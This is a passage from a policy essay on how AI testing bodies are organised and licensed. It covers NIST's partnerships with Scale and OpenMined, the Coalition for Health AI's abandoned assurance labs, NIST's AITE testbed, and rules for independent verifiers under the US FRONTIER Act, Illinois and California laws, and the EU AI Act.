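The two sides signed a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract under which a federal laboratory and an outside partner do research together. NIST's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA)* (2009) explains the usual terms. Both sides can contribute staff, facilities and equipment. The partner can also give NIST money, but NIST can't give any to the partner. The two sides can keep the results confidential for up to five years. Each side can own what its employees invent, and the partner has the first option to license any invention that NIST's researchers make during the project.

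These terms suit a company that already has money. Four engineers starting a laboratory could not pay their salaries from a CRADA, though they might gain a useful method and a well-known partner. Unlike accreditation, a CRADA does not require anyone to assess how well the partner carries out tests.

A CRADA must not create a conflict of interest for NIST or its research staff. NIST's explanation of these agreements includes no similar rule about the partner's interests. This matters because Scale does business with AI developers, one of which, Meta, later bought a large stake in it.

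### What came of it

In February 2025, Scale promised to give developers more details "in the coming weeks". The first benchmark from the agreement, DualChem, appeared more than 20 months later, on 28 October 2026. Sehwag (2026) writes in *Introducing DualChem* that CAISSI and other government experts helped decide the benchmark's scope and question categories, while Scale contributed its experience in building evaluations. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the government chose chemistry after Scale asked which area of national security to start with.

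Scale scored models on ambiguous chemistry questions and also measured how much the models helped people. Participants with a bachelor's degree in chemistry scored about 32% on dual-use tasks without a model and about 48% with one. This result, which came from the partnership, is closer to what a government needs to know than a model's own score.

There is less evidence that the testing service has been used. Neither Sehwag nor FedScoop mentions a developer that submitted a model under the agreement, or a foreign institute that received the results. Fenkell said he couldn't share details of any other work with CAISSI, so some testing may be confidential. CAISSI has continued to make agreements directly with large developers, adding Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to MeriTalk.

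Scale's work abroad has differed from what it described in 2025. In July 2026 it announced a separate partnership with IMDA, the Singaporean agency behind the Starter Kit. *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark* (Sehwag, 2026) presents the first result, a test of 19 models on Singapore's law. Of the test's 1,100 original questions, 760 leave out a fact that the answer depends on, such as the driver's speed in a question about the penalty for speeding. Models without web search did not ask the user anything in about 39% of the scenarios with missing facts.

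This benchmark also suggests that testing once and sharing the results is less useful when the subject is local. Every institute in the network may want to know whether a model helps people make poisons, but few outside Singapore need to know how well it understands Singapore's traffic law.

Besides working with Scale, CAISI signed a CRADA in March 2026 with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for working with data its owners can't share. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) explains that the two organizations will study how to test AI when the model, the data or the test itself has to stay confidential. A good method would be valuable to private laboratories, whose clients often withhold information because it is confidential.

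### The plan for health AI laboratories

Confidential data is a particular problem in medicine, because a laboratory can't test a program for detecting heart failure without records of real patients, and hospitals hold those records. Shah, Halamka and colleagues (2024) proposed a solution in *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories*, which the medical journal JAMA published online in December 2023. They argued that there was plenty of guidance on evaluating medical AI but no national mechanism for applying it. They wanted a public-private partnership to support laboratories that would test models, follow them over time and across hospitals and groups of patients, and share reports on their performance.

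The paper also considered alternatives, including local, government and commercial laboratories and help for developers to test their products locally, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Increased Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Is Your AI Algorithm Ready for Prime Time?* argues that requiring every hospital to set up its own laboratory would put small hospitals at a disadvantage because they have fewer resources, and that commercial laboratories run by large AI developers would raise ethical problems. Shah and colleagues recommended starting with a few laboratories that tried different approaches.

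Two of the paper's nine authors were federal officials: Troy Tazbaz, a senior official at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and Micky Tripathi, the national coordinator for health information technology. A third author, Brian Anderson, is a doctor who leads the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI). The coalition began in 2021 and became a nonprofit in March 2024. Its members include hospitals, technology companies, startups and patient groups. Tazbaz and Tripathi joined its board as nonvoting members.

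Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* explains why the Biden administration liked the idea. The FDA lacked the staff and money to check so much AI. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees the FDA, also expected that many applications would need evaluations that accounted for local conditions. In September 2024, HHS deputy secretary Andrea Palm announced that the administration would launch a national network of laboratories. Anderson said at the time that he didn't know what the announcement meant.

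The coalition scaled back its plans during 2024. Early that year, Anderson expected about 30 laboratories to open by the end of it and to publish their findings in a registry, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Envisions Federated Network of 30 Assurance Labs*. By October he was promising two by the end of the year. That month about 80 people from member organisations met in Las Vegas and discussed questions that a company would need answered before opening a laboratory: who its customers would be, who would pay for the tests, and how it would disclose conflicts of interest.

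### The coalition's rules for testers

The coalition set out its requirements in 2025. By then it had replaced "assurance labs" with the broader term "assurance service providers". It also called its approval "certification", although it was closer to accreditation, because it covered the provider and not any product. Hill (2025), in *CHAI Assurance Service Provider Certification Handbook*, lists four main conditions:

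1. The provider discloses conflicts of interest and includes the same duty in its contracts with customers.
2. It has an outside auditor's report, known as SOC 2 Type II, showing that it protected data properly over a period of time. A provider still working towards this report could also qualify.
3. It names the sources of its data and obtains a statement from each one that the data meets the customer's requirements.
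4. If it issues validation reports, it uses the coalition's test methods for that type of product, such as its method for programs that predict sepsis.

The handbook bans payments that depend on a test's outcome, and a hospital that supplies data must not have exclusive control over the testing. An organisation that both supplies data and sells AI must keep the two activities separate. The penalties for breaking the conflict-of-interest policy are mild. A provider receives a warning the first time, loses its listing for three months the second time and is removed the third time, but can apply again after a year.

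These rules cover the quality of the data more thoroughly than what the public learns from it. The developer approves the parameters for the performance report and decides whether to publish the results. A hospital using the registry would therefore see only the results that developers chose to publish. Shah and colleagues had wanted reports that could be widely shared.

### A laboratory without customers

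In spring 2025, the coalition certified its first provider, a partnership between the software company BeeKeeperAI and two medical schools, Icahn at Mount Sinai in New York and Morehouse in Atlanta. The schools had prepared patient data for testing programs that deal with chronic heart failure. BeeKeeperAI's software brings a developer's model and the patient data together in a protected environment, so the developer can test the model without revealing its secrets or receiving the patients' records.

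The arrangement was technically promising, but Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms* reports that no models were being tested or waiting to be tested. BeeKeeperAI's chief executive, Michael Blum, said that many startups' products were less ready than they claimed. Those already selling a product worried that another validation "could create waves for them". Developers also had to pay for the testing, at a price that depended on the data and the complexity of the model.

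Hospitals might have created demand by asking for these tests, but one of the main things they wanted to know was how a model would perform on their own patients. The provider could only show how it performed on a nationally representative group. Suppose a program detects 90% of heart failure cases and wrongly flags 10% of patients without the condition. In a specialist clinic where 20% of patients have heart failure, about 69% of its alerts will be correct. In a general clinic where 5% have it, only about 32% will be correct, even if the program's detection and false-alarm rates are the same, so staff there will mostly be checking false alarms.

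Anderson now calls the laboratories a misstep. He told Fierce Healthcare that the coalition had expected doctors and nurses to care most about testing before a purchase, but they cared more about monitoring products already in use. One large hospital told him it was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. By his account, the coalition gave up the laboratory plan in early 2025 but didn't announce the change until June. It then moved from planning third-party testing to other useful work, certifying companies such as Signal1, which sells software that helps hospitals manage their AI tools.

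### The objection that competitors would be judges

Before the first laboratory opened, critics had also objected to the influence of large hospitals and technology companies over the coalition. These organisations helped to found and fund it, and some of them compete with the startups whose products the laboratories would test. In June 2024, Republican lawmakers wrote to the FDA that they supported its aims but were worried about "outsourcing" its role to an organisation in which small businesses were not guaranteed a place. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in health startups, argued that large companies would control who could enter the market.

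Tazbaz and Tripathi left the board the following month. Tripathi said he left because he had been appointed the department's chief AI officer, and the FDA said it no longer needed to be involved at that level. The Biden administration continued to promote the idea of laboratories until it left office.

The Trump administration rejected both the coalition and the idea of paying for laboratories. In October 2025, deputy health secretary Jim O'Neill and FDA commissioner Marty Makary wrote in the Washington Examiner's *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again* that their predecessors had handed a regulator's work to companies that profit from it. They refused to make taxpayers fund any regulatory model that the government could not hold accountable. Gizmodo quoted O'Neill as telling Politico that nobody should feel compelled to submit work "for the analysis of their competitors". He wanted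 AI companies to deal with federal agencies without the coalition as a "middleman", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Deputy Secretary O'Neill talks radical transformation of government and AI*.

Anderson replied that the coalition's work was voluntary and meant to inform policy, not to replace regulation (Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition*). He pointed out that its 3,000 members included startups and smaller health care providers (KFF Health News' *HHS Declares Coalition For Health AI Won't Squeeze Out The Startups*). He told Fierce Healthcare that the coalition had engaged with the government only when asked to.

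O'Neill and Makary exaggerated when they wrote that the previous administration had given the coalition the power to regulate. The coalition had no such power, as O'Neill himself told Politico, and its handbook says its testing is not part of any government process. But a voluntary test can become hard to avoid if the largest hospitals start to require it, and having federal officials on the coalition's board made such a requirement more likely.

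The conflict of interest was also real. Mount Sinai supplied data to the first provider and was an investor in BeeKeeperAI. BeeKeeperAI's software could protect a startup's code from a hospital that might compete with it, but the hospital still helped prepare the patient data. A dataset with too few patients of one type could make a good model look bad or hide a fault in a poor one. The coalition responded with disclosure and a separation of roles, which is less strict than OSHA's requirement of complete independence.

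The October attack probably did not end the laboratories, since Anderson had dropped them months earlier. He attributes that decision to hospitals' needs, not politics. He has a reason to say so, because he still wants to work with the administration, but the first provider's lack of customers supports his explanation. The attack may still have reduced support for the coalition. Microsoft and Amazon, both founding members, left soon afterwards.

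### What the coalition does now

In February 2026, the coalition replaced its certification scheme with a broader Partner Program and asked its partner companies to stop calling themselves certified. It now mostly writes guidance and helps organisations use AI. In May, CHAI (2026) published two guides on AI in decisions about who qualifies for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The guides recommend that no system deny anyone coverage without human involvement. In July, CHAI announced pilots of generative AI in ten public health agencies, with licences donated by Anthropic and OpenAI. CHAI says a group it convened in August is preparing advice for hospitals on defending against attacks that use frontier models.

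The problem that Shah and colleagues described persists. In *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*, Hughes (2026) reports that several states are setting up programmes to test medical AI while federal regulation stalls. Anderson told her that the industry's biggest obstacle was a lack of proof that the products work, rather than policy.

### NIST's open testbed

NIST's Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) offers another way to test models on data that their makers have not seen. In a road map for the program published in July, NIST (2026) describes its role as that of a neutral third party. A data provider submits a dataset that nobody else can access, along with a task to perform on it, and learns how leading models handle the task. A model provider submits a model for NIST to run on the datasets it holds, and can then compare the model with others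 on the same data.

NIST keeps the data in a closed environment so that developers can't train their models on it. It protects the models and data as controlled unclassified information, a federal category for sensitive material that is not secret. It posts the results for every submitted system, including the developer's name and a measure of uncertainty. NIST does not endorse any product, and it warns in its *FAQs* that a model that does well on these tasks may not do equally well on new ones.

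The testbed is still very small. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests. The first has 641 trials on controlling quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that can hold single electrons. The second has 10,000 trials on reading images of variations in the human genome, and the third has 3,000 on recognising emergencies in images. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) explains that all three require models that work with both pictures and text. NIST had results from only one model at the launch. It hopes to offer hundreds of tests eventually, but has set no dates.

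A private laboratory could use the testbed to check its own work. Suppose a laboratory that tests security cameras has 3,000 unpublished images and finds that a certain model misreads 12% of them. It submits the images to NIST, which runs the same model and finds an error rate of 7%. The laboratory then knows that the two set-ups differ, perhaps because its instructions to the model were unclear or its automatic grader marked correct answers wrong. It can look for the cause before sending a client a misleading report. The laboratory would also learn how other models performed without running them all itself.

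One drawback is that NIST wants data that others can't access, so the laboratory might not be able to keep using the same images in tests for clients. Another is that AITE tests models, while most private laboratories earn their money from testing applications. A laboratory could cite a model's AITE result in its report on a hospital's chatbot, but it would still have to test the chatbot.

### One partner, a coalition or an open facility

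Choosing one partner gives a public body access to skills it lacks, and a small team can manage the relationship. But it puts other laboratories at a disadvantage, especially when the test has to remain secret. Rival laboratories can't offer the DualChem test while its questions are private. NIST could reduce this problem by holding the questions on a testbed like AITE and running them on any model that a laboratory or developer submitted. Scale would still get credit for writing them. NIST has not announced such a plan, but it intends to make AITE secure enough for sensitive government data.

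A coalition can bring in hospitals and their data, which a government can't easily get from a single testing company. But federal officials joined this coalition's board before anyone had settled who would pay for the tests or how to handle conflicts of interest. HHS could have published its own conditions and recognised every laboratory that met them, as OSHA does. A new administration would also have found that kind of support easier to keep. When officials support a particular organisation, a laboratory that invested because of their support can lose that support at the next election.

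An open facility avoids most of these disputes, but NIST can't yet accept every data provider. In the early phases, it will choose them by how easy their tests are to add and how much impact they are likely to have. The testbed also does little to find customers for private laboratories. Its public results may even put off the companies Blum described, which already have a product on sale and fear what another test might find.

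## The case for licensing testing bodies by law

Singapore and Britain run voluntary programmes that help companies find a good outside tester. But these programmes don't reach companies that would rather avoid testing. Supporters of licensing therefore want the law to require outside checks, or at least reward them, and want the state to decide who is fit to carry them out.

A law can require companies to hire an auditor, license auditors, or do both. Illinois has created a duty to hire an auditor, which gives auditors customers but doesn't ensure that they are competent. California is setting up a system of approval, which would help customers identify competent auditors but wouldn't oblige anyone to hire them. A bill in Congress would combine the two for the largest developers. The European Union's AI Act also combines them, but only for a small share of AI systems.

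### Fathom's model

Most American proposals follow a model developed by Fathom, the nonprofit that Andrew Freedman heads. The government decides what result it wants, such as adequate protection against catastrophes. It then licenses several independent verification organisations (IVOs), which compete for developers' business and judge whether each developer achieves that result. The IVOs choose their own tests and can improve them without waiting for a new law. The government can revoke the licence of an IVO that does poor work.

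Fathom (2026) argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than lawmakers can write rules for it. Freedman wants verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes" instead of a perfect set of rules that soon goes out of date.

This is looser than the American scheme for electrical laboratories, in which OSHA lists the test standards each laboratory may use. AI has few such standards, so it makes sense to let verifiers propose their own methods. But the licensing official then has to judge methods that may have little in common. Two licensed verifiers could also examine the same model and reach opposite conclusions, even if both followed their approved plans.

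The licensing model originally offered legal protection to companies that passed. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the source of the bill. An early version, from 2025, was voluntary but would have given developers of certified AI models a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Companies were meant to accept scrutiny in exchange for less legal risk. California removed this protection before the bill became law.

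### The American texts compared

The table covers a discussion draft, a bill and three state laws. It draws on DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

| Text | Who approves the tester | What the tester checks | How often | Who sees the result | What can follow a failure |
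|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, section 112 (draft, June 2026) | The director of CAISI, now CAISSI | Compliance with the law, and whether risk controls are adequate | Twice a year, and on request | The director | Referral to federal and state attorneys general, fines |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), very large developers | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Whether controls on catastrophic risk are adequate | At least every six months, and on request | The Under Secretary in full, the public with redactions | Fines for breaking the rules, an emergency order if the danger is imminent |
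| FRONTIER Act (bill), all large developers | Nobody | Whether the developer follows its own safety framework | Yearly | Officials and the public, with redactions | Fines for breaking the rules |
| Illinois SB 315 (law) | Nobody | Compliance with the law, and internal controls | Yearly from 2028 | Two state offices and the public, with redactions | Fines for breaking the rules |
| California SB 813 (law) | The state's Government Operations Agency | The risks of an AI system or model | When a company chooses | No duty to publish | No penalty for the developer |
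| California AB 1405 (law) | The same agency, through a register | Controls needed to comply with state law | When a company needs such an audit | The audited company | No penalty under this law for the audited company |

Virginia has also passed a law on IVOs, but it only tells state officials to study whether such a system would work.

### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. Section 112 would have required large frontier developers to hire licensed IVOs. Its rules would have expired after three years. During those three years, the draft would also have blocked state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models.

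The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that groups representing industry, civil society and labour opposed the draft. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The House Democratic Commission on AI came out against it within hours.

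On 23 July the two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It keeps the licensed IVOs, the twice-yearly reports and the referrals to attorneys general, but has no expiry date. "Large" developers, which have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months, need a yearly audit by a competent third party, which doesn't need a licence. Only "very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period, also need a licensed verifier.

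An auditor checks whether the company follows its safety framework, while the IVO has to assess whether the framework and the company's risk management are good enough. A company that promises to run a weak test before each release, and does so, can pass the audit and still fail the IVO's assessment.

Under the bill, a developer's precautions are good enough if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could seriously harm more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

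This standard could allow a lot of risk. Suppose an IVO expects a model to bring benefits worth $50 billion a year and estimates a 1% yearly chance of an accident costing $500 billion. The expected loss is $5 billion a year, so the model would pass if the IVO simply compared the two sums. It would still pass if the chance of an accident were 9%. The Under Secretary could write stricter minimum requirements for assessments, but the IVO would still have to estimate a model's economic and social benefits, which AI testers usually don't know how to do.

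### How a federal assessment would work

An organisation applying for a licence would have to submit a plan describing its tests, staff and subcontractors, and how it would keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary would have to find that the plan is adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry. Once hired, the IVO could ask for unredacted documents, access to systems and interviews with staff. The developer could impose reasonable security rules, and the IVO would have to report any important limits on its access.

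Suppose an IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer on 1 March and recommends stronger protection against theft of the model. The developer has until 15 March to tell the IVO in writing what it has done or will do. The IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is adequate. By 31 March the developer must send the Under Secretary a summary that includes this opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the original report. If officials think the developer has removed too much, they can ask the Under Secretary to review the redactions.

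If the developer's plan is inadequate but the danger isn't imminent, the next step is less clear. The U.S. House text doesn't directly require the developer to follow the recommendations, although the Under Secretary is supposed to specify by regulation when corrective action is mandatory. The Under Secretary can also order another assessment. The fines, of up to $1 million a day, are for violations such as refusing access, failing to hire an IVO or misleading the government.

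If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, including its use inside the company. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Anyone bound by the order who violates it could be fined up to $10 million a day, and a person who does so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

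The bill leaves a large gap between a recommendation and an emergency order. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses early. That would be an improvement, because the information from an assessment may not help much several months later, when a catastrophe is imminent.

Under the bill, an IVO loses its licence if a model it verified fails to meet the standard, unless the IVO had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer didn't carry out. This gives IVOs a strong reason to report what they find, but it may also encourage them to recommend every precaution they can think of, so that they can later say they gave a warning. A long list of recommendations would make it harder for officials to see which problems matter most.

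### Where the bill stands

The bill has six sponsors from both parties and was still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress begins in January 2027, it will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

The next version will probably treat state laws differently. The July text would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline under which states could keep laws that protect people more than the federal law does. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that she has not released the full text.

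Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Ted Lieu, one of the party's new House leaders, is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. It would also set a federal minimum that states could exceed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Federal audits therefore have influential supporters, but it is too early to say whether a new law would include licensed IVOs.

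### Illinois requires audits but licenses nobody

Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. From January 2028 they must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it and hire an independent auditor each year.

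No state office approves the auditors. The law requires them to have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, and to follow generally accepted auditing standards. The developer initially decides who meets these requirements. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version earlier than the one Pritzker signed, bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and bans fees that depend on the result. It also lets the developer restrict auditors' note-taking and require them to read documents on its premises.

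The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law, explains any deviations and recommends improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a redacted copy and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Levi and colleagues write that only the attorney general can enforce the law, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum fine for a first violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue. Frontier developers with far higher revenue will probably worry more about bad press than about the fine.

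### California approves testers but requires no tests

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's two laws on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813, tells the Government Operations Agency to decide by January 2028 how auditors can apply to become independent verification organizations (IVOs) and what they must show. The agency has to consider the auditors' expertise, methods and independence from the companies they assess. IVOs may charge those companies market rates, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result.

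The agency must also decide when to suspend or remove an IVO, for instance after a cybersecurity lapse or a misleading report. Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature a yearly account of its methods and any funding changes that could affect its independence. The law doesn't require companies to hire an IVO or to publish the IVO's findings.

Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, says it carries out one of the main recommendations of the governor's expert panel on AI, which called for independent third-party evaluations. His office describes the framework as voluntary and flexible. It is more modest than the January 2026 version of the bill, which would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety.

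The other law, AB 1405, makes registration compulsory for auditors. From January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the agency. SB 813 defines such an audit as a check on the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors have to show their registration number in advertisements, and they can't seek a job with a company while auditing it. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

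Auditors join the register under AB 1405 by giving the agency information and paying a fee, and they must then follow rules on conduct. The official digest of AB 1405 describes no test of their technical skill. Designation as an IVO under SB 813, by contrast, calls for evidence of competence. The foundation Omidyar Network (2026) supports the two laws as complementary, and they do fit together, since AB 1405 removes dishonest auditors and SB 813 identifies skilled ones.

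The register could be expensive to run. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports that the agency estimated an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If fees from 100 registered firms had to cover all of that, each firm would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily afford this, but a laboratory with four employees would have to reconsider whether the work was worth it. The final cost may differ, and the state could pay part of it.

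### The EU's notified bodies

The EU has long licensed private testers, called notified bodies, to check products such as medical devices and lifts. The AI Act of 2024 extends this system to some high-risk AI.

The Act lists eight areas in which certain uses of AI count as high-risk: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections. In seven of them, the company providing the system assesses it itself, without a notified body. The company checks its quality management and technical documents against the law, signs a declaration and registers the system. A recruitment tool that ranks applicants can therefore reach the market without an outside assessment.

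Biometrics is the exception. The provider of a remote identification or emotion recognition system can assess its own system only if it has fully applied European standards, or equivalent specifications, that the Commission recognises for this purpose. Otherwise, a notified body must assess the system. If the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

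Under the EU AI Act, AI in a regulated product follows the assessment rules for that product. If a medical device already needs a notified body, for example, that body checks the AI requirements in the same assessment. The Act doesn't require notified bodies to assess general-purpose models. The European Commission supervises those itself, so the EU has no equivalent of an independent verification organization (IVO) for frontier models.

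In a biometric assessment, the notified body examines the provider's quality management and the system's technical documents. It can ask for the training and test data, and it must carry out its own tests if it isn't satisfied with the provider's. A certificate lasts up to four years. The provider needs a new assessment if it changes the system substantially, and the notified body can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the system no longer meets the requirements. The provider can't lawfully put the system on the market without a valid certificate.

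A firm that wants to become a notified body applies to the notifying authority in its own member state and names the kinds of AI it wants to assess. It must show that it is competent, keeps information confidential and is independent of the providers whose systems it assesses and of their competitors. Accreditation is a convenient way to prove this. The authority then informs the Commission and the other member states, which have two weeks to object if the firm is accredited and two months if it relies on other documents.

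A firm may have little reason to hurry to seek designation. The postponement to December 2027, which came partly because the standards were late, covers all eight listed areas. The extra 16 months give firms time to seek designation, as BSI is doing for its biometric service, but a laboratory that hired staff for the original date will have no customers who are legally required to use it until the end of 2027. If good standards appear by then, many biometric companies will be able to assess themselves, so notified bodies may have less work than they expected.

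### Should a passed test protect a company in court?

The legal protection offered as a reward in the early version of SB 813 was the most disputed part of Fathom's model. Supporters argue that a voluntary system needs to offer companies something valuable. A jury may also struggle to decide what a careful AI developer would have done, and a licensed expert's judgement could help. If the standard is high, the public gets safer models, and developers know in advance what the law expects of them.

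The objection is that people who had no say in choosing the tester would suffer the losses from its mistakes. Suppose a model passes an assessment in January, the company adds a feature in February, and in March the feature helps a thief empty 1,000 bank accounts. With a strong legal shield, the company could point to its January certificate, and the victims might recover nothing. The company would also have less reason to look for dangers the tester hadn't checked.

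California's final text is a sensible compromise. An audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. The company can use the January audit to argue that it was careful, and the victims can reply that the audit came before the new feature. But this gives companies a weaker reason to volunteer for audits. Unless large customers or insurers start asking for an IVO's assessment, SB 813 may produce a list of qualified verifiers who get little work.

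The FRONTIER Act gives licensed verifiers (IVOs) broad protection from lawsuits but gives developers none. Nobody could sue a licensed IVO over losses from a catastrophic risk in a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. If a cyberattack destroyed $2 billion of property but hurt nobody, the victims could not recover their losses from the IVO, even if the IVO had deliberately ignored that risk.

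There is a reasonable argument for some immunity. A verifier with 50 employees can't pay a $2 billion claim and may be unable to insure against one, so without protection few organisations would apply for a licence. The EU instead requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance, unless the member state takes on the liability, but most of their work concerns products whose accidents are smaller and easier for insurers to price. Capping an IVO's liability would be better than near-total immunity, because a careless IVO would still lose money. Under the current bill, its main penalty would be losing its licence.

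### Doing only what the law requires

Companies may also treat the legal minimum as the goal. A developer that now invites evaluators to look for anything dangerous might replace them with an auditor who works through a checklist. This risk is greatest where the company writes the promises that the auditor checks, as in Illinois and under the White House accord.

The IVO assessment is the best available reply, because it covers whether the precautions are adequate. Publishing the reports also helps, because journalists and customers can compare one company's thorough test with another's superficial one, even when both companies complied with the law. Heavy redactions would make this comparison harder, so the federal procedure for challenging them is valuable.

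Licensing can also slow improvements in testing, because a verifier that has won approval for one method may hesitate to change it. To address this, the FRONTIER Act requires each IVO to explain how it will keep its methods up to date, and makes obsolete methods a reason to revoke its licence. Whether this works will depend on whether officials can recognise an obsolete method.

### A shortage of verifiers

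Few organizations evaluate frontier AI, and the FRONTIER Act would reduce the number of candidates further because it requires an IVO to be independent of the AI industry as a whole. An evaluator that earns most of its income from developers might not qualify, and neither might an accounting firm that sells AI products.

The bill's timetable takes some account of the shortage. Very large developers don't have to hire an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with room for a client. But the bill sets no date for the first licence, so a lack of good applicants could postpone the assessments indefinitely. Licensing a single IVO with room for only one client would also start the one-year period for every very large developer, and they might all need that same firm when the year ends.

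Two other provisions should help the market grow. An IVO can give part of an assessment to a specialist subcontractor while remaining responsible for the whole. A laboratory that knows only about biological weapons could therefore take part without its own licence, although it would have to meet the same rules on conflicts of interest and confidentiality. The Government Accountability Office, which reviews federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and what keeps others from entering the market.

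Illinois avoids the bottleneck by not licensing anyone, but takes a greater risk with quality. Its first audits are due in 2028. California's criteria for IVOs should be ready that year, and California's register becomes compulsory a year later. The first auditors in Illinois may therefore start work before any state has checked their skills. Illinois could later reduce this risk by accepting only auditors approved by California or the federal government.

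### Several licensers at once

A laboratory serving the whole American market might eventually need a federal licence, a Californian registration and perhaps approval from other states. At a panel on 1 December 2026, Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued for one national standard because inconsistent rules are especially costly for small businesses. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, also quotes Utah state representative Doug Fiefia, who called three years "a lifetime in AI" in opposing the earlier idea of blocking state laws for that long.

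Schruers's point about small businesses is weaker for frontier audits, because these laws apply only to companies with large revenues. Rep. Obernolte's office says the FRONTIER Act's spending thresholds are meant to spare smaller companies unnecessary paperwork. Small testing firms have more reason to worry, since they would have to satisfy each licenser separately.

Mutual recognition would solve much of this problem. The earlier text of the Illinois law lets a developer comply by following federal rules that the state considers at least equivalent, including rules on independent audits. California's agency must align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable, and accept reports written for similar requirements. If governments follow through, one good audit could serve several of them.

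Trahan's plan for a federal minimum would create harder cases. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is more protective. Illinois covers a frontier developer with $600 million in yearly revenue even if it spends little on AI, while the July bill would exempt it under a spending threshold. Illinois exempts a company with $60 million in revenue over three years and $1.5 billion in AI spending, but the bill would cover it. Neither the Illinois law nor the bill is more protective in every case, so a court might have to compare them provision by provision.

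The July bill's ban on new obligations would also affect the states unequally. It applies to duties that states place on AI developers, which probably include a yearly audit like the one in Illinois. However, it is unclear whether a law signed before the federal one counts as "new". California's two laws mainly regulate the auditors, so they would be more likely to survive. A state that wanted to keep some control over AI testing might find it safer to license testing bodies than to require developers to undergo audits.

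## The case for testing by public bodies

A licensed verifier would still be a private organisation paid by the developer it examined. Supporters of public testing want government scientists to carry out the most sensitive tests themselves.

Some tests may require secret information, which public bodies are better placed to get. To judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, a tester may need to know at which steps such attempts usually fail, and governments share that knowledge with very few outsiders. A public body can also pass its findings directly to officials with the power to act on them. And because taxpayers fund it, it doesn't risk losing a contract by reporting bad news.

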